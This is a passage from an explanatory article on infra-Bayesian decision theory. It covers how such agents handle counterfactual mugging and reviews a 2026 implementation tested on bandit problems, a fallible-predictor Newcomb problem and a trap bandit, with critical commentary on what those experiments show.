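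As elsewhere, infra-Bayesianism therefore helps by not requiring an exact hypothesis. Realizability is especially doubtful here, because an agent cannot perfectly model a predictor that perfectly models it. An infra-Bayesian agent does not need to describe most of Omega. Suppose its hypothesis about counterfactual mugging is only that Omega asks for $100 on heads and gives at least $1,000 on tails to agents it predicts would pay. The amount above $1,000 may depend on anything. Paying then has an expected value of at least 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $450, and refusing guarantees nothing, so the agent pays. A Bayesian would need a probability for every possible amount and everything it depends on.

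The update rule described earlier also lets the infra-Bayesian agent make each decision when it arises. Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage of being well-defined enough to run as code in an agent that learns from its environment. So far this is mainly an advantage in principle. In her exchange with the critic, Kosoy said that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for fuzzy supra-POMDPs, though she thought one very likely exists. Even ordinary POMDPs, where the agent has a single distribution and no predictor, are *PSPACE-hard* to solve, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP.

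## The 2026 experiments with an implemented agent

Most results so far are theorems about idealised agents. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems that have finitely many outcomes and are *stateless*, meaning that the agent's choices do not change the situation it faces next. Twelve participants in SPAR, a research mentorship programme, wrote the paper with their mentor, Paul Rapoport, and released the code.

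### How the agent works

The agent stores an infradistribution as a short list of a-measures, the corners of its set of minimal points. The corners are enough because every policy has its worst case at one of them. The agent also needs to update only the corners. The first two steps of the update are linear and renormalising changes every a-measure in the same way, so points between corners stay between the updated corners, and no new corners appear.

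Each a-measure also contains a probability distribution over whole histories, which the program has to compress. If an arm pays 1 with a fixed probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the order of past results doesn't matter, so the program records only the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R. Such a history has probability

p^R × (1 − p)^(N − R)

Within each a-measure, learning is ordinary Bayesian updating. A measure may be a weighted mixture of several values of *p*. Suppose it starts with equal weight on 0.3 and 0.7, and the arm has paid 7 times in 10 pulls. That history is about 30 times as likely under 0.7 as under 0.3, so the measure now gives the next pull a 0.69 chance of paying.

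At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates the worst-case expected reward of each policy on a grid, for example "choose the first option with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2" and so on up to 1.
2. It selects the policy with the highest value and draws an action from it. The program passes both the action and the policy to the environment, so that a simulated predictor can respond to the policy.
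3. It updates its list of a-measures on the resulting observation.

### A check against a Bayesian agent

The first experiment tests whether the infra-Bayesian agent behaves like a Bayesian agent in a case where the two should agree. Both agents choose repeatedly between two arms with fixed reward probabilities, and both start with a uniform prior over the same finite grid of possible values for those probabilities. The infra-Bayesian agent holds that prior in a single a-measure, so taking the minimum over its a-measures has no effect.

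Aryal and colleagues ran the agents in four environments. The second arm was better in all of them, by different amounts. With matching random seeds, the two agents had exactly the same regret and the same probability of choosing each arm. This is evidence that the code is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer either agent.

### Two arms with unknown probabilities

In the second experiment, the environment chooses new reward probabilities before every pull, by a mechanism that may be adversarial. The agent knows only that the first arm's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second arm's is between 0.4 and 0.8. The second arm has the better worst case, 0.4 rather than 0.3, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls it and averages at least 0.4.

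Each Bayesian comparator puts all its prior probability on one corner of the permitted range. An agent with such a prior never updates its beliefs, so its largest possible regret per pull can be calculated from the intervals.

| Bayesian's fixed belief (first arm, second arm) | Arm it always pulls | Largest regret per pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4 | Second | 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.8 | Second | 0.3 |
| 0.7, 0.4 | First | 0.5 |
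| 0.7, 0.8 | Second | 0.3 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's largest regret is also 0.3, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, so in the worst case it does better than only one of the four corner priors. Aryal and colleagues point out that a uniform prior over the permitted range would also lead a Bayesian to the second arm. They say the experiment is meant to show how a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals do not supply.

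The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing in this experiment. Even if the first arm gives more reward for thousands of pulls, the agent stays with the second. Aryal and colleagues argue that this is correct because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switches.

But an agent can guard against that without ignoring its experience. Kosoy and Pathak note that with finitely many arms, it can use Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds the first arm gives an average reward of 0.7 and the second 0.4. An agent that always pulls the second arm gives up 3,000 in total reward, while Exp3's regret is on the order of 100. Even against an adversary, Exp3 averages at least about 0.4 in the long run, because the second arm never averages less than that.

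The agent is inflexible because it has only one hypothesis, and no record of rewards within the intervals contradicts it. In the theory, an agent normally has many hypotheses, each with a prior weight. One of them might be "the first arm's probability of reward is always at least 0.6", and an agent that gave this hypothesis some weight could learn to rely on it.

### Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

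The third experiment is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor reads the probability *p* with which the agent's policy one-boxes. If its accuracy is α, it predicts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

At α = 0.5, the prediction is a coin toss that does not depend on the policy. At α = 1, the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing equals the probability that the policy assigns to it.

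An agent that always one-boxes gets $10 when the predictor is right and nothing when it is wrong, so it earns 10α on average. One that always two-boxes gets $1 when the predictor is right and $11 when it is wrong, or 11 − 10α on average. The two are equal when

10α = 11 − 10α

which gives α = 0.55. A policy that randomises earns a weighted average of these two amounts, so it never does better than both. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. With the traditional prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold would be only 0.5005.

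In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when α was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below. Aryal and colleagues also report optimal choices in a coordination game and in Death in Damascus, where the agent must choose between two cities and Death waits in the one it predicts the agent will choose. Some versions of these problems require a random choice, which the policy grid allows.

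In the Newcomb experiment, the program gives the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, α, so the agent has nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty that would require considering a worst case. It one-boxes because it compares whole policies and knows how the prediction depends on each. An updateless Bayesian with the same information would make the same choices. A causal agent would two-box and do worse whenever α exceeds 0.55. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an evidential agent would also one-box, but argue that it does so for the wrong reason and can choose badly in similar problems.

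An ordinary reinforcement learner would have been a harder test of the claim to outperform classical methods. Under any fixed policy, the prediction here doesn't depend on which action the agent happens to draw, so two-boxing earns $1 more than one-boxing on average. A learner that keeps trying both actions and compares their average rewards therefore cannot settle on one-boxing. (The learner in Kosoy's earlier example does learn to one-box, but its predictor foresees the action itself.)

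Aryal and colleagues cite a general 2021 theorem by Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse, which shows that learners of this type can converge only to *ratifiable* policies, whose actions look best given that the environment predicts that policy. The theorem gives a reason to score policies instead of actions. But the simulation does not show that an infra-Bayesian agent can discover for itself that the environment depends on its policy, since the program gives it that information.

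### The trap bandit

In the fourth experiment, the agents have to learn which of two arms is more likely to give a reward, and they may also risk a large loss. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents start with equal weight on the two possible arrangements. These are the only outcomes in a safe world, but in a risky world each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000.

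The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent puts the safe and risky possibilities in a set without weights, but keeps ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more often. It is *greedy*, meaning it always chooses the arm with the highest current value. Aryal and colleagues tested both greedy Bayesian agents and ones that use Thompson sampling. They measured regret against an agent that knows the true world.

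| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4.0% |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4.0% |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, 99% prior on risk | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 609.6 | 960.0 | 65.0% |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, 1% prior on risk | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
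| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40.0 | 0% |
| 99% safe | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 99% safe | Thompson sampling, 1% prior on risk | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1 per cent chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm would then yield 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 a pull on average, 9.6 less than the other arm. A regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to pulling the trapped arm once, and 960 to pulling it all 100 times.

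At the start, the agents cannot tell the arms apart, so even a cautious agent may pull the trapped one. As the agents begin to learn from the results which arm gives a reward more often, the infra-Bayesian agent avoids that arm because it is far worse if the world is risky, and pulls the other. The greedy Bayesian agent with a 99 per cent prior on risk does the same.

The greedy Bayesian with a 1 per cent prior values the trapped arm, which has the higher reward, at 0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6 and the other at 0.3. It keeps pulling the trapped arm until a disaster proves the world is risky. The probability of at least one disaster in 100 such pulls is about 63 per cent, close to the reported rate. Thompson sampling hardly reduces the damage, because it too starts nearly certain that the world is safe.

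The same caution explains the infra-Bayesian agent's poor result in safe worlds. It typically pulls the worse arm 99 times out of 100 and loses 0.4 each time, which gives a regret of 39.6. It cannot discover that the world is safe, because the arm it pulls behaves identically in safe and risky worlds.

Avoiding the higher-reward arm therefore loses 0.4 a pull in a safe world and saves 9.6 a pull in a risky one. This raises the average reward when more than 4 per cent of worlds are risky, since 0.04 × 9.6 = 0.96 × 0.4. The experiments use 99 per cent and 1 per cent, on either side of that threshold. When 1 per cent of worlds are risky, the medians leave out the rare disasters, but these add only about 0.01 × 600 = 6 to the greedy Bayesian's average regret, so it still does much better than the infra-Bayesian agent.

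Four per cent is also roughly the prior probability of risk at which a greedy Bayesian becomes cautious. A greedy Bayesian that gave safe and risky worlds equal weight would value the higher-reward arm at −4.3 and avoid it, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. Kosoy answers the charge of pessimism by saying that disaster hypotheses have limited weight in the prior. That doesn't help the infra-Bayesian agent here, because it assigns no weights to the safe and risky possibilities. If it did, it would be a Bayesian, since it has no other Knightian uncertainty.

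### The claim to outperform classical agents

The paper's title claims only that infra-Bayesian agents do better in the *worst case*, and they did so against some of the Bayesian agents tested. But each Bayesian agent that did worse was certain or almost certain of something false. A uniform prior in the interval experiment and an equal prior on safe and risky worlds in the trap bandit would have made a Bayesian agent about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one. The results support the narrower claim that maximin protects an agent from a badly chosen prior when the agent knows the range of possibilities but has no good grounds for weighting them.

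The experiments also do little to test the main argument for infra-Bayesianism, which concerns worlds too complex for any of the agent's exact hypotheses to describe. In all four experiments, the infra-Bayesian agent's set contains the true environment, and the programmers could describe it completely. Even the badly misled Bayesian agent in the trap bandit gives the true hypothesis a weight of about 1 per cent, and it fails because it learns of the danger only through a disaster. A stronger test would include features that neither agent could model exactly, and would compare the infra-Bayesian agent with Exp3 and existing methods for robust planning.

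Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret remains linear, so it can grow in proportion to the number of pulls. In the interval experiment, the agent can lose 0.3 a pull indefinitely. This doesn't contradict the √T bounds discussed earlier, which measure regret against the maximin value. By that standard, the agent has no regret in this experiment, because it always averages at least 0.4.

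Scaling up the program would be difficult. A policy grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 entries for two actions and 92,378 for ten. A weighted mixture of hypotheses can also have many corners, because it combines every corner of one hypothesis with every corner of the others. Mixing twenty hypotheses with two corners each could produce about a million corners. The agent could avoid this by storing and updating the hypotheses separately, but it would still need compact descriptions of their histories.

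Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation, such as with neural networks, to future work. They say some extensions are under way, and they give priority to problems that require decisions over several steps. Such problems would let researchers compare the infra-Bayesian update directly with separate conditioning, which none of the four experiments does.

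The later work on fast algorithms for robust bandits is theoretical, but programmers could test those algorithms in simulations like these. Kosoy and Pathak regard bandits as a step toward robust versions of more complex problems, because bandit problems are among the simplest in which a learner interacts with its environment.
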